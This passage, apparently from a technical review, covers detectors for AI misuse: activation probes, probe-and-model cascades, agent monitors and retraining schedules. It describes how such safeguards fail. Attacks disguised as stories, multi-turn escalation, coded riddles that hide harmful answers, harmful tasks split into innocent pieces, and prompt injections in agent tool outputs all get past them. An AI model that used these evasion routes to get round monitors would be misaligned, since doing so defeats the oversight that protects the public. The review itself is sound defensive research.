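Nearly all the improvement came from the biology conversations, where a detector cannot succeed by recognising the subject. At a 1% false-positive rate, the method raised the true-positive rate by 35.55% relative to strong streaming baselines. On Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary AUROC rose only from 0.974 to 0.982, while its low-false-positive variant rose from 65.4% to 82.2%. Averaging the top windows accounted for 13.5 points of that 16.8-point rise, and the variance penalty for the other 3.3.

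In chemistry, the gain over the older probe was only 1.7 to 2.8 points, which the training data may explain. For chemistry, a language model had written a harmful and a harmless query for each combination of rule, type of user and situation, so chemical vocabulary was probably already a weaker shortcut. The published comparisons of settings such as K also use the test sets, which may make the gains look slightly larger than they would be on new data.

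### Where the remedy stops working

The new probe works if harmless people mention a dangerous term once while attackers keep returning to the subject. But experts also keep returning to the subject, and He and colleagues acknowledge that the probe still performs worse in long professional conversations full of technical terms.

Their examples of failure include players of *Plague Inc.*, a game whose aim is to infect the world with a disease. A player who asks for advice is planning how a pathogen should spread, and keeps planning throughout the conversation. Most of the probes flagged these players. This weakens the case for using general signs of planning as a cue instead of vocabulary, because these players show those signs and only the fictional setting makes their requests harmless.

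To test the effect of vocabulary separately, the researchers paired about 64 terms associated with biological weapons with 12 harmless contexts, such as crossword clues, spelling corrections and questions about word origins. A language model wrote a prompt for each combination, and a second model rated how suspicious each prompt looked. The researchers kept only the 448 prompts with the lowest possible rating.

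Every probe had a lower AUROC on these prompts than on the main biology tests. The new probe beat the older one by 1.5 points on Llama 3.1 8B and 2.7 on Qwen3 8B, but another design scored higher than both on each model. The test may understate the problem, since the filter removed any harmless prompt that a language model flagged as even slightly suspicious.

A language model fine-tuned as a classifier lost about as much accuracy as the probes, even though it reads the whole exchange and doesn't combine window scores. The way probes combine scores can make reliance on keywords worse, but it can't be the only cause.

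A probe trained only on English reached an AUROC of 0.997 on other languages, so it was not matching on spelling. This fits the earlier finding that probes can detect encoded requests once the model can read the code. In both cases the probe could be responding to the topic, since translating or encoding a request doesn't change its topic.

Biology and chemistry also differed in which activations worked best. Each layer of a language model has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. Both add their outputs to a running total called the residual stream, which most earlier probes used. In chemistry, the feed-forward outputs worked best for all three models, beating the residual stream by 6.6 to 12 points. In biology, the attention outputs worked best for Llama and Gemma, while the feed-forward outputs were slightly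 better for Qwen3.

A developer who copied the biology settings to chemistry would therefore have lost accuracy, even after retraining the probe on chemical data. The differences could come from the datasets as well as the hazards, since one consists largely of obfuscated attacks and the other of synthetic questions. He and colleagues trained a separate probe for each hazard and did not test the biology probe on chemistry, so their results don't show whether the two signals overlap.

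### A short attack in a very long input

Averaging protects against false alarms from single words, but it can miss an attack in a long text. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied this problem using cyberattack probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Each long input combined a short request with the contents of several code repositories. The harmless inputs averaged more than 900,000 tokens. In the attacks, the harmful request came at the start, at the end or just before the last repository.

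One of the designs tested was an attention probe, which takes a weighted average of the token scores. Each token's weight is proportional to exp(s), where s is a learned function of the activations. Suppose an attack has 50 tokens with s = 5 and every other token has s = 0. In an input of 1,000 tokens, the attack gets 89% of the total weight. In an input of 900,000 tokens, it gets 0.8%, so the score depends almost entirely on the surrounding code.

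The table shows how several designs performed when the developers tested them on long inputs. Except where noted, the probes were trained only on short inputs.

| Probe | Attacks missed | Harmless inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average over tokens | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long inputs | 1.34% | 1.17% |
| Attention probe, switched to a maximum over tokens | 0.0% | 43.97% |
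| Selected design | 3.03% | 1.23% |

Training on long inputs fixed the attention probe but took 22 times the resources of training on short ones, because the activations for a million tokens take up so much memory. Taking the maximum score over single tokens caught every attack without extra training resources, but each token in a million-token input could trigger a false alarm.

As a compromise, the selected design computes an attention-weighted average within each stretch of 10 tokens and takes the highest of these averages. An attack then has to stand out only within its own stretch, however long the input is, and a single odd token has less influence than under a plain maximum. This brought the miss rate close to that of the probe trained on long inputs.

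The ordinary attention probe did about as well as any of the newer designs on a group of public datasets where the training and test examples came from the same source, so these tests would not have revealed its weakness.

A design that suits long code may do badly on expert conversation. He and colleagues retrained Google's selected design on their own data and compared it with their own probe. On Llama 3.1 8B, Google's design scored 93.4% when the harmless examples were ordinary chats but 19.6% on the biology conversations, where their own probe scored 68.3%. An isolated suspicious passage in a large codebase may well be an attack, but in a conversation between biologists it is probably just terminology. The best way to combine scores therefore depends on where harmful and harmless users tend to put suspicious words, which could easily differ between hazards.

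### Attacks that develop over several turns

Kramár and colleagues also generated conversations that begin with harmless or ambiguous security questions and escalate to openly malicious requests. The selected probe missed 26.25% of these attacks, compared with 8.58% of short attacks. Only 41 of the 3,175 examples in its listed training data were multi-turn attacks, which may partly explain the gap.

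The matching hard negatives are conversations that develop in a similar way but never become malicious. The probe flagged 11.48% of them, compared with 6.71% of short hard negatives. The multi-turn rates in the study are all consistent with a test set of 61 conversations. If that is the size, 11.48% is seven false alarms, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 22%.

These figures also depend on the threshold. When the researchers gave missed attacks less weight in choosing the threshold, the same design flagged only 1.64% of the multi-turn hard negatives but missed 39.38% of the attacks. A threshold may also become unsuitable when the guarded model is updated. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) reports that such updates can change a probe's false-positive rate while barely affecting its AUROC.

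Every attack in the multi-turn test ends with an openly malicious request, so a probe could catch the attack by reacting to that request alone, without recognising the plan as it develops. Scoring each conversation after every message would show whether the probe recognises the plan. If it does, its score should rise before the user asks for anything explicit, and rise less in the matching harmless conversations.

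A test with disguised requests suggests that the selected probe relies heavily on explicit wording. Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote short attacks as stories in which the harmful request was a natural part of the plot, and another model checked that the answers were still harmful. The probe missed 42.46% of these stories, but only 2.41% of attacks that used known jailbreaks, such as adding a string of characters to the original request. Those jailbreaks often leave the request intact, so a probe that depends on its wording can still detect them.

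Gemini 2.5 Flash, a prompted language model, did better on the stories than the probe but still missed 20.65% of them. The more capable Gemini 2.5 Pro missed 33.87%. Flash also missed fewer multi-turn attacks than the probe, at 13.51%, but it flagged 19.67% of the multi-turn hard negatives, so it was not clearly the better detector.

### Sending uncertain cases to a language model

The probe and the language model make different mistakes, so a cascade can do better than either alone. Kramár and colleagues built a cascade with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the second stage, and it had a lower overall error than Flash alone at roughly one-fiftieth of the cost. The error bars are wide and mostly overlap, so the saving is much more certain than the improvement in accuracy.

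Error was lowest when the probe passed only a small share of the inputs to Flash. The study's main text puts this share at 8%, but an appendix puts it at about 3%. Sending more inputs to Flash made the results worse, because Flash misclassified some inputs that the probe got right.

The saving depends on the probe giving uncertain scores to the inputs it misclassifies. A probe trained on cyberattacks might give every request about a new hazard a confidently low score. Flash would then examine none of those requests, even if it could easily detect the new hazard.

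### Adding up changes over an agent's conversation

An AI agent works through a long series of messages and tool outputs, so an attack can consist of steps that each look permissible. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents*, describe a monitor called DART that adds up the changes in an agent's activations as the conversation proceeds. (They are a different group from the Wang and colleagues who tested probes on rewritten prompts.)

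After each new message or tool output, the monitor records the activations at the last token of one layer. Call them h_0 before the conversation starts and h_{i+1} after segment i. The researchers take the average change per segment in harmful conversations and subtract the average change in harmless ones, which gives a direction u. The score of a segment and the running total are

r_i = (h_{i+1} − h_i) · u

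A_t = r_0 + r_1 + … + r_t = (h_{t+1} − h_0) · u.

The second equality holds because the intermediate activations cancel. The running total is therefore a linear probe on the agent's current activations, minus a constant that depends on the system prompt. Two conversations that lead to the same activations get the same total, whether the user escalated gradually or made one blunt request. The sum is still useful because it shows how much each segment contributed, and therefore which one probably caused an alarm.

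The monitor raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold, which the researchers set so that about 10% of a separate set of harmless conversations would set off the alarm.

The scores of harmless segments can hide an attack in this total. Training makes harmful segments score higher than harmless ones on average, but it doesn't make harmless segments score zero. In an early diagnostic test with Qwen3 8B, the average harmless segment scored about −6. After three such segments, the total is −18. If the fourth contains an attack that scores +10, the total rises to −8, which is still below the −6 it had after the first segment. A threshold low enough to catch the attack would therefore have raised a false alarm at the first segment. In that test, the total peaked at the first segment in all 40 harmful conversations, although the first attack came at about the fourth turn on average.

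Wang and colleagues removed the drift by changing u. They computed the average change in harmless conversations as a vector of length 1, b, and replaced u with

u − (u · b) b,

which deletes the part of u that lies along b. They then did the same for the directions in which harmless changes varied most. On ASEval, a benchmark that inserts harmful instructions into otherwise ordinary agent tasks, they removed 16 directions in all. The table shows the results on 40 harmful and 40 harmless conversations per model.

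| Model | AUROC before | AUROC after | Attacks caught before | Attacks caught after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 0.712 | 0.958 | 33% | 78% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.644 | 0.897 | 25% | 75% |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.603 | 0.979 | 7% | 75% |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B | 0.573 | 0.946 | 12% | 85% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.710 | 0.943 | 40% | 60% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.651 | 0.942 | 10% | 78% |

The AUROC rose from 0.57–0.71 to 0.90–0.98. After the change, the monitor raised no false alarms on any model, but the test included only 40 harmless conversations per model, so the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 7%.

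The deleted directions mostly represented the form of the conversation. In the two models the researchers examined, the average harmless change mainly tracked how far the conversation had progressed. The other main directions separated tool outputs from user messages, and one tool from another.

Fomin had tried something similar, deleting the directions that identified each dataset, but average accuracy fell. In his data, a prompt's source often determined its label, so information about the source was mixed up with information about harm. Wang and colleagues chose their directions from harmless conversations alone. Their method might work for other detectors if developers can collect enough harmless traffic from the new setting, which is much easier than collecting attacks.

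Drift mattered much less on MT-AgentRisk, a benchmark in which every turn of an attack advances the harm. The original direction already had an AUROC of at least 0.99 there. With the drift removed, the monitor caught every attack and flagged about 12% of harmless conversations on average.

### What the agent monitor detects

A control experiment shows that a direction of this kind responds mostly to whether the context contains an inserted instruction. Wang and colleagues trained the direction on Qwen3 8B with attacks in an agent's tool outputs, then used it to score four kinds of constructed context.

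| Context | Average score | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing inserted | −14.5 | 0% |
| Long harmless text with no instruction | −7.3 | 0% |
| Harmless instruction in the attack's format | +8.6 | 98% |
| Harmful instruction in the same format | +21.5 | 100% |

The second row rules out text length as the explanation. The third row shows that, at this threshold, whether the inserted instruction was harmful made almost no difference to whether the monitor flagged it. Flagging a harmless inserted instruction can be correct, since an agent should follow its user and ignore commands in the documents it reads. But a misuse detector is meant to detect harm, and a monitor used for that purpose would be relying on the instruction's form.

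A weaker harm signal remained, as harmful instructions scored higher than harmless ones in the same format. The researchers also kept the format fixed, varied only the goal, and tested on goals not used in training. The average score for separating harmful from harmless goals was 0.97 across the later layers, on a scale where 1 is perfect. When the harmless goals also involved actions with outside effects, such as sending something, the score was 0.89. The activations therefore contain information about harm that is not tied to particular goals, but a monitor trained in the usual way relies little on it. The tests used one model and artificial contexts, so the size of the signal in real conversations is uncertain.

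Changing the activations along the direction also changed what the agent did. On Qwen3 14B, the researchers took 37 cases in which the agent had carried out an attacker's instruction and pushed the activations back towards their usual value. At the best setting, the agent dropped the attacker's action and continued the user's task in 68% of cases. Outside the middle layers, the same push worked in 5% of trials. The direction thus seems to play some part in whether the agent follows an inserted instruction, but that is different from representing whether the instruction is harmful.

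Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, independently found the same weakness in six agent models, including Qwen3 8B. The usual test compares the moment when an agent reads an attack with other moments in the same conversations. A classifier reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98 on this test using only seven numbers that describe the position in the conversation and the lengths of the texts. It did not use the content of the texts or the model's activations.

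They then retrained the probes with two kinds of matched harmless example: the same moment in the same task without the attack, and a harmless notice in the attack's format. They also added attacks stripped of their formatting. The table shows the median share that the probes flagged in applications also used in training.

| Test case | Usual training data | With matched examples |
|---|---|---|
| Same moment, no attack | 80% | 17% |
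| Harmless notice in the attack's format | 98% | 11% |
| Harmless instruction to a human reader | 90% | 33% |
| Attack without its usual format | 98% | 96% |

The probes improved on harmless instructions to people even though training included none, so what they learned extended beyond the two types of example. But each type mostly reduced false alarms on text of its own kind. Adding only the attack-free moments cut false alarms on such moments from 57% to 22%, but cut those on look-alike notices only from 96% to 89%. A developer therefore has to know or guess which surface cues matter before collecting examples to correct for them.

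In applications absent from training, the retrained probes still raised few false alarms, but at the default threshold they caught only 58% of attacks without the usual format, compared with 95% for the original probes. They still separated these attacks from attack-free moments better than the original probes did (AUROC 0.85 against 0.78), so a lower threshold could catch some of the missed attacks.

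Length can mislead tests on ordinary chat too. Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, point out that in CoSafe, an older collection of multi-turn attacks, every harmful conversation has three user messages and every harmless one has one, so counting messages gives perfect accuracy. They built a new set in which all conversations have eight turns and each attack type has harmless counterparts on the same topics. Llama Guard 3's AUROC was close to 1.0 on this synthetic set but fell to 0.695 on attacks written by people, while Qwen3Guard's stayed at 0.997. In that second test, the harmful and harmless conversations came from different collections, so a detector could have used differences in style to tell them apart, even with equal numbers of messages.

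Wang and colleagues come closest to holding the topic fixed in conversations without tools. They paired 600 multi-turn attacks with harmless conversations about the same person, organisation or event. Each question in these attacks looks innocent, and the harmful goal is clear only when the questions are read together. Without drift removal, the monitor caught at least 92% of the successful attacks on five of the six models and flagged 11% of harmless conversations on average. On the sixth model, Qwen3 30B-A3B, it caught only 14% of the successful attacks.

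This is some of the better evidence that a detector can respond to more than the subject of a conversation. It does not show that the detector recognised a plan, because the harmful and harmless conversations came from two separate releases, whose questions may be worded differently. The failure on one model also means a developer could not assume the signal would be available on the next one.

The monitor did much worse when the agent chose an unsafe action on its own, without an inserted instruction or a task divided into innocent steps. On Agent-SafetyBench, which tests such behaviour, the AUROC was 0.65 to 0.71 for the more capable models and near chance for the weakest. More complex classifiers did not help. On R-Judge, another set of agent records without inserted instructions, Wang and colleagues trained on four areas of use and tested on the fifth. The average AUROC was 0.77 for Qwen3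 8B and 0.80 for Qwen3 32B. The highest scores were about 0.95, on finance, and the lowest were 0.61 to 0.65, on household and other connected devices.

Wang and colleagues exclude openly malicious user requests, the central case for a misuse detector, from the monitor's scope. They have not tested it on AgentHarm, a benchmark of such requests in 11 categories of harm, but they expect a weak signal there because an agent carrying out a harmful request makes much the same tool calls as one doing ordinary work.

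## How often detectors need retraining

A detector that works at launch can fail later because attackers find new ways to disguise their requests, ordinary users start asking about different things, or the developer changes its rules or its language model. Each of these changes requires a different fix, ranging from a new setting to weeks of expert work.

### Four kinds of upkeep

The easiest fix is to reset the threshold. This is enough when the detector still ranks harmful messages above harmless ones but flags too many or too few, for example because harmful messages have become more or less common. A threshold chosen on one body of text can flag a different share of messages in another. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues set two of their systems to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. On production traffic, one system refused 0.073% and the other 0.038%.

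A developer may also want a new threshold when the messages haven't changed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, which replaced Fable 5 in September, says the company chose a wider safety margin because the new model is better at cyberattacks. A missed attack would do more damage, so it makes sense to also block requests that look less suspicious.

If people start making harmful or harmless requests in new ways, the developer has to refit the detector on labelled examples of those requests. If the rule for what counts as harmful changes, or the developer wants to cover a new hazard, experts must first write the new rule and then produce examples of requests that are harmful and harmless under it.

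Activation probes also need retraining when the company releases a new chatbot, because the new model's activations differ from the old one's even for identical messages. A guard model that works from text can stay in place. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues trained their research probe on activations from Claude Sonnet 4 and the production probe on activations from Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The developer can refit the probe without new labels by running the old labelled conversations through the new model, recording the activations and fitting new weights. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues used only about a quarter of their training set for the probe, because more examples did not improve it. The refitted probe still needs testing, because Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on the same data from different random starting points varied a lot in quality.

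| What changed | Usual repair | What the developer needs |
|---|---|---|
| How common harm is, or how ordinary traffic scores | Reset the threshold | Recent harmless messages, plus attacks to check detection |
| How people phrase or disguise requests | Refit on new examples | Labelled examples of the new requests |
| The rule or the hazard | Write rules and data, then refit | Experts, and harmful and harmless examples on the same subject |
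| The monitored model | Refit the probe and reset its threshold | Old labelled text and the new model's activations |

Refitting one stage of a cascade can require changes elsewhere in the cascade. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues compute the final score as 0.55 times the probe's raw score plus 0.45 times the guard model's. Suppose an attack scores 2 on the probe and 4 on the guard model, for a total of 2.9, and the system blocks anything above 2.5. If a refitted probe ranks messages just as well but gives scores half as large, the same attack scores 2.35 and is not blocked. The developer would have to rescale the probe's scores or choose new weights and a new threshold.

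### A simple schedule

Suppose a refit costs R and removes all the losses that have built up from missed attacks and false alarms. Losses then grow by g for each week since the refit, so after t weeks they run at gt per week. Over an interval of T weeks they add up to gT²/2. Adding the cost of one refit and dividing by T gives

mean weekly cost = R/T + gT/2.

A longer interval spreads the cost of the refit over more weeks but lets losses grow. The slope of this curve is −R/T² + g/2, which is zero when

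T = √(2R/g).

With R = 20 and g = 0.4, the best interval is √100, or 10 weeks. The mean weekly cost is then 4, half of it from refits and half from losses.

The schedule doesn't have to be precise. Refitting every 5 weeks or every 20 would bring the weekly total to 5, only 25% above the minimum. The best interval depends on the square root of g, so a developer who misjudged g by a factor of four would get the interval wrong by only a factor of two. This helps because developers can rarely measure g for misuse, and they have to judge how bad missed attacks and false alarms are to put both in the same unit.

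By the same formula, transfer between hazards could save money. Suppose a developer covers five hazards, each with R = 20 and g = 0.4. Five separate detectors would cost 20 a week in total. A shared detector would accumulate losses from all five hazards, so g would be 2. If new examples from one hazard also repaired the detector on the other four, R would still be 20, and the best interval would be about 4.5 weeks, at a cost of about 9 a week. If every refit needed new examples from all five hazards, R would be 100, and the best interval would be 10 weeks, at a cost of 20 a week, the same as for separate detectors.

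Published transfer tests mostly measure whether training a detector on one hazard helps it detect another at a single point in time. They do not measure whether retraining a detector to catch a new disguise in cyberattack requests also helps it catch the same disguise in requests about chemical weapons. This determines how much separate retraining each domain needs.

### New attacks arrive suddenly

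The features that spam and malware filters rely on may become less useful over months, but a new jailbreak can work fully on the day someone finds it. Suppose a new attack style appears every 20 weeks on average, with no losses before it appears and losses of 8 a week from then until the detector learns to catch it. Averaged over many attacks, the weekly loss still grows by 8/20 = 0.4 for each week since the last refit, so the formula gives the same answer as before, a refit every 10 weeks at a cost of 4 a week.

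However, the formula no longer gives the best policy. A developer who noticed each new style and refitted within a week would spend 20 on the refit and lose 8 every 20 weeks, or 1.4 a week, and would have no reason to refit between attacks. If the developer took 15 weeks to notice, the cost would rise to 7 a week, which is worse than the fixed schedule.

Even that comparison makes the fixed schedule look better than it is, because it assumes that each scheduled refit includes examples of the new attack. If nobody has noticed the attack, the training data contain no correctly labelled examples of it. Missed attacks may even be labelled harmless, in which case the refit would train the detector to let them through.

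Fable 5's cybersecurity classifier needed an unplanned refit within weeks of the model's release on June 9, 2026. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to get the model to identify software vulnerabilities, and on June 12 the US government restricted access to the model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on June 30, describes a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic says the technique had exposed only routine defensive work that weaker models could also do.

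The new classifier also flagged harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. R should therefore include the false alarms that rushed retraining adds, as well as the cost of experts and computing.

### Alarms based on labels

Instead of following a calendar, a developer can refit when an alarm indicates that the detector has become less accurate. One of the best-known alarms is the Drift Detection Method (DDM), which João Gama and colleagues published in 2004. It tracks a classifier's error rate on a stream of labelled examples. After i examples, the error rate is p and its standard error is

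s = √(p(1 − p)/i).

DDM stores the values of p and s from the point where their sum was lowest, as p_min and s_min. It issues a warning when p + s reaches p_min + 2s_min, and signals drift when p + s reaches p_min + 3s_min. The developer can then train a new classifier on the examples that arrived after the warning.

Suppose a company keeps testing its detector on fresh attacks from hired testers, and the detector has missed 50 of the first 1,000. If that is the lowest point so far, p_min is 5%, s_min is about 0.7%, and the alarm level is about 7.1%. If the testers then switch to a style that the detector misses 20% of the time, DDM will typically declare drift after about 100 more attacks. With a history of 10,000 attacks at the same 5% miss rate, DDM would need about 300, because the old results dilute the new ones.

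Albert Bifet and Ricard Gavaldà's ADWIN, published in 2007, deals with this problem by keeping a window of recent results and testing many ways of splitting it into an older and a newer part. When the error rates of the two parts differ by more than chance would explain, ADWIN drops the older part. The window therefore grows while the detector's performance is stable and shrinks after it changes.

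Both methods would be nearly useless on a random sample of chatbot traffic, because attacks are so rare there that missing all of them would barely change the overall error rate. The developer has to track missed attacks separately, which requires a steady supply of known attacks.

Those attacks also have to change over time. The classifiers for Fable 5.1 caught essentially everything in Anthropic's test of harmful cyber requests. That test contains only older requests, so the score will stay the same if attackers invent a new disguise.

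Anthropic also uses an automated attacker, a language model that adapts to the safeguards. It gets up to 400 calls to the guarded model, learns which requests were blocked, and can return to an earlier point in the conversation to try something else. Each task has a goal that a program can check, such as encrypting a victim's files, so successful attacks can be labeled reliably and immediately. Fable 5.1 was about as robust as Fable 5 against this attacker. A developer could run such a test every week and feed the results to DDM or ADWIN, although the attacker might not discover the methods that real users find.

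### Alarms based on inputs alone

Other alarms need no labels. The developer trains a classifier to tell recent messages from older ones, as Lucas and colleagues did with card payments from different days, and raises an alarm if the classifier does much better than chance. This takes little work, but the alarm can go off when people have only moved to new, harmless topics, and it can miss a change in the methods used for misuse.

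For example, biology questions might rise from 2% to 4% of traffic when university terms begin. In samples of 10,000 messages from before and after, the count would rise from about 200 to 400. That difference is more than eight standard errors, so the alarm would fire. But if the students ask the same sorts of harmless questions as before, the detector is just as accurate on biology as it was in the summer, and refitting it would not help.

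Suppose every attacker adopts a disguise that the detector misses. If 1 message in 100,000 is harmful, the samples will probably contain no attacks, and even a comparison of all traffic would barely show the change. So the true-positive rate could fall from 90% to zero without setting off the alarm.

An input alarm is still useful as a reminder to recheck the false-positive rate, which depends on harmless traffic.

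The decision to retrain also involves costs, which a drift alarm does not account for. *When to Retrain a Machine Learning Model* (Florence Regol and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method that forecasts how a model's performance will change, allows for uncertainty in the forecast, and weighs the expected losses against the cost of retraining. The method outperformed existing ones on seven classification datasets. It needs some record of past changes in performance, so it is more likely to help with gradual decline than with the first appearance of a new jailbreak. Nobody appears to have published a comparison of fixed and triggered retraining for misuse detectors.

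### Late and missing labels

Payment companies update their fraud detectors often, but they learn late whether most payments were fraudulent. Andrea Dal Pozzolo and colleagues (2018), in *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, modelled this problem using more than 75 million transactions over three years. Investigators check only a few alerts each day and label them quickly. Labels for all other payments arrive later, once cardholders have had time to report any they did not make.

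Investigators' verdicts arrive sooner than the delayed labels, but they are few and cover only payments the detector flagged. The delayed labels are plentiful and mostly cover ordinary purchases, so a single classifier trained on both learns mostly from them. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues got more accurate alerts by training one classifier on the verdicts and another on the delayed labels, then averaging their scores.

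Delayed labels also raise the cost. If labels arrive d weeks late, a newly refitted detector is already d weeks out of date, and the mean weekly cost becomes R/T + gT/2 + gd. The last term does not depend on T, so only faster labels can reduce it, and the best interval in the earlier example is still 10 weeks. A three-week delay adds 1.2 to the weekly cost on any schedule.

Spam filters get labels much sooner, because users mark unwanted messages. Delany and colleagues' 2005 filter was retrained on its errors every day and given newly selected features every month. Small corrections take little work, so a developer can make them often and leave larger updates for later.

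Misuse detection has no one like the cardholder who reports a fraudulent charge, so a missed request for help with a weapon usually never gets labeled. Refitting the detector only on reviewed flags would therefore teach it nothing about the attacks it misses.

Outside reports can fill part of this gap. Anthropic set up a programme for security researchers to report ways around Fable 5's cyber safeguards. Once a researcher reports a new technique, the company can search the past traffic it still holds for other uses of it. According to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*, Anthropic generally retains data for 30 days, partly to catch new attacks and reduce false alarms. If an attack goes unnoticed for 15 weeks, most of the early examples will probably be gone.

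### Generating examples from written rules

When real examples are scarce, a developer can generate synthetic ones. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the method Anthropic uses for weapons.

1. Experts write a "constitution", which lists permitted and restricted kinds of content. For chemical weapons, the permitted list includes explaining high-school chemistry and the properties of household chemicals, and the restricted list includes acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals.
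2. A language model without training to refuse harmful requests writes queries for each category, along with harmful and harmless answers. Another model filters out accidental refusals.
3. Software varies the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them or inserting them into known jailbreaks.
4. A language model reads descriptions of known jailbreaks and invents further attacks.
5. The developers train classifiers on the results, together with a pool of ordinary harmless text.

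The permitted list produces harmless examples full of chemical terms, which makes vocabulary alone a less reliable sign of misuse. The ordinary text came from contractors, not from Claude's users, so it could still differ from real traffic. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues suggest that more representative data might improve later versions.

Anthropic first tested the method with prototype classifiers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In more than 3,000 hours of attempts, no tester found a jailbreak that got answers to all ten target questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The company then wrote a new constitution for chemical weapons and trained new classifiers on a smaller model. With these classifiers, the system refused over 95% of the jailbreak attempts held out of training, compared with 14% without them. Refusals on ordinary traffic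 rose by 0.38 percentage points.

Because Anthropic generated new data and trained again, this result shows that the procedure can be repeated with new rules, but not that a trained classifier transfers to a new hazard. The prototype also covered chemical weapons, so the developers already had experience with the subject.

A developer using a guard model that accepts a written policy, such as gpt-oss-safeguard, would only have to edit the policy, but Sadhu and colleagues' results are a reason to test the edit before using it.

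### Failures that new examples cannot fix

Some attacks succeed because the detector never receives the information it needs. Anthropic's 2025 system used one classifier for the user's message and another for the model's answer. Attackers got around the second by setting up a code in the question. In one illustration, the user poses a riddle about capturing "winter's breath", and the clues describe how to make hydrochloric acid. Someone who saw only the answer could hardly tell what it was about, so training on more such answers would not help much.

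Cunningham, Wei and colleagues responded by having one classifier read the question and the answer together. They used an existing type of input classifier and needed no special training method. Testers looked for serious vulnerabilities, meaning attacks that got answers to more than five of eight weapons questions, with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. They found 13 in 695,000 queries with the older system and 2 in 226,000 with the new one.

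Testers found one such vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts on the later production system, which adds a probe. At the older system's rate, they would have found about four, so luck could explain some of the improvement.

Other attacks consist of requests that the rules allow. The testing company Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours attacking Fable 5.1's safeguards. In ten sessions, its testers split an attack into pieces that each looked defensive or educational, without revealing the target or the overall aim. Four of these sessions led to a working exploit, each time with the help of a less capable model. Under Anthropic's policy, its classifiers were right to pass the individual requests. If Anthropic relabelled these requests as harmful and retrained the classifiers, it would also block legitimate work, so it might be better to link related conversations or restrict access to certain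 users.

### What developers have disclosed

Anthropic has published the most about updates to its detectors. The table lists the changes it announced for the Fable models in 2026.

| Date | Cybersecurity | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| June 9, Fable 5 | Classifier with a wide safety margin | Almost all biology queries blocked |
| June 30 | New classifier after the Amazon report | No change announced |
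| August 7 | No change announced | Rules rewritten, new data generated and classifier retrained |
| September 1, Fable 5.1 | Finding flaws in source code allowed, fewer false alarms | Fable 5's safeguards kept |

The detectors for the two hazards were updated on different schedules because they had different problems. The June update responded to a new attack, while the August update corrected a rule that Anthropic had deliberately made too broad. Anthropic spent "several weeks" rewriting the biology rules and consulted experts inside and outside the company, so the rewrite involved much more than routine retraining.

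The two hazards' training data also differ. The biology data came from the written rules. For Fable 5.1's cyber classifiers, Anthropic started with a collection of harmful exchanges, modified them to resemble the jailbreaks it was most worried about, and repeatedly added attacks from automated testers. It gave extra weight to long tasks by AI agents because these make large-scale abuse possible. R and g are therefore unlikely to be the same for both hazards.

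Separate safeguards also let Anthropic give different users different access. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one verification programme for the life sciences and another for cybersecurity. Approved organisations can use Mythos, which is the same model as Fable with looser safeguards. A single detector for harmful intent would make this harder. It would have to identify the type of hazard as well as the harm, so that Anthropic could relax it for a vaccine laboratory without also allowing cyberattacks.

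None of these Anthropic documents gives a retraining interval. Anthropic warns only that its cyber classifiers may change in response to feedback and experience. Google and OpenAI do not appear to have disclosed how often they retrain their detectors either. The dates in the table show when Anthropic announced changes, and it may have made others without announcing them.

Probes need rechecking at least as often as new models are released. Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards begin with a probe on the model's activations, so Anthropic would need to refit or at least recheck that probe for each new model, even if attackers and users had not changed their behaviour. Fable 5.1 came out 12 weeks after Fable 5, and Fable 5.2 followed about 10 weeks later.
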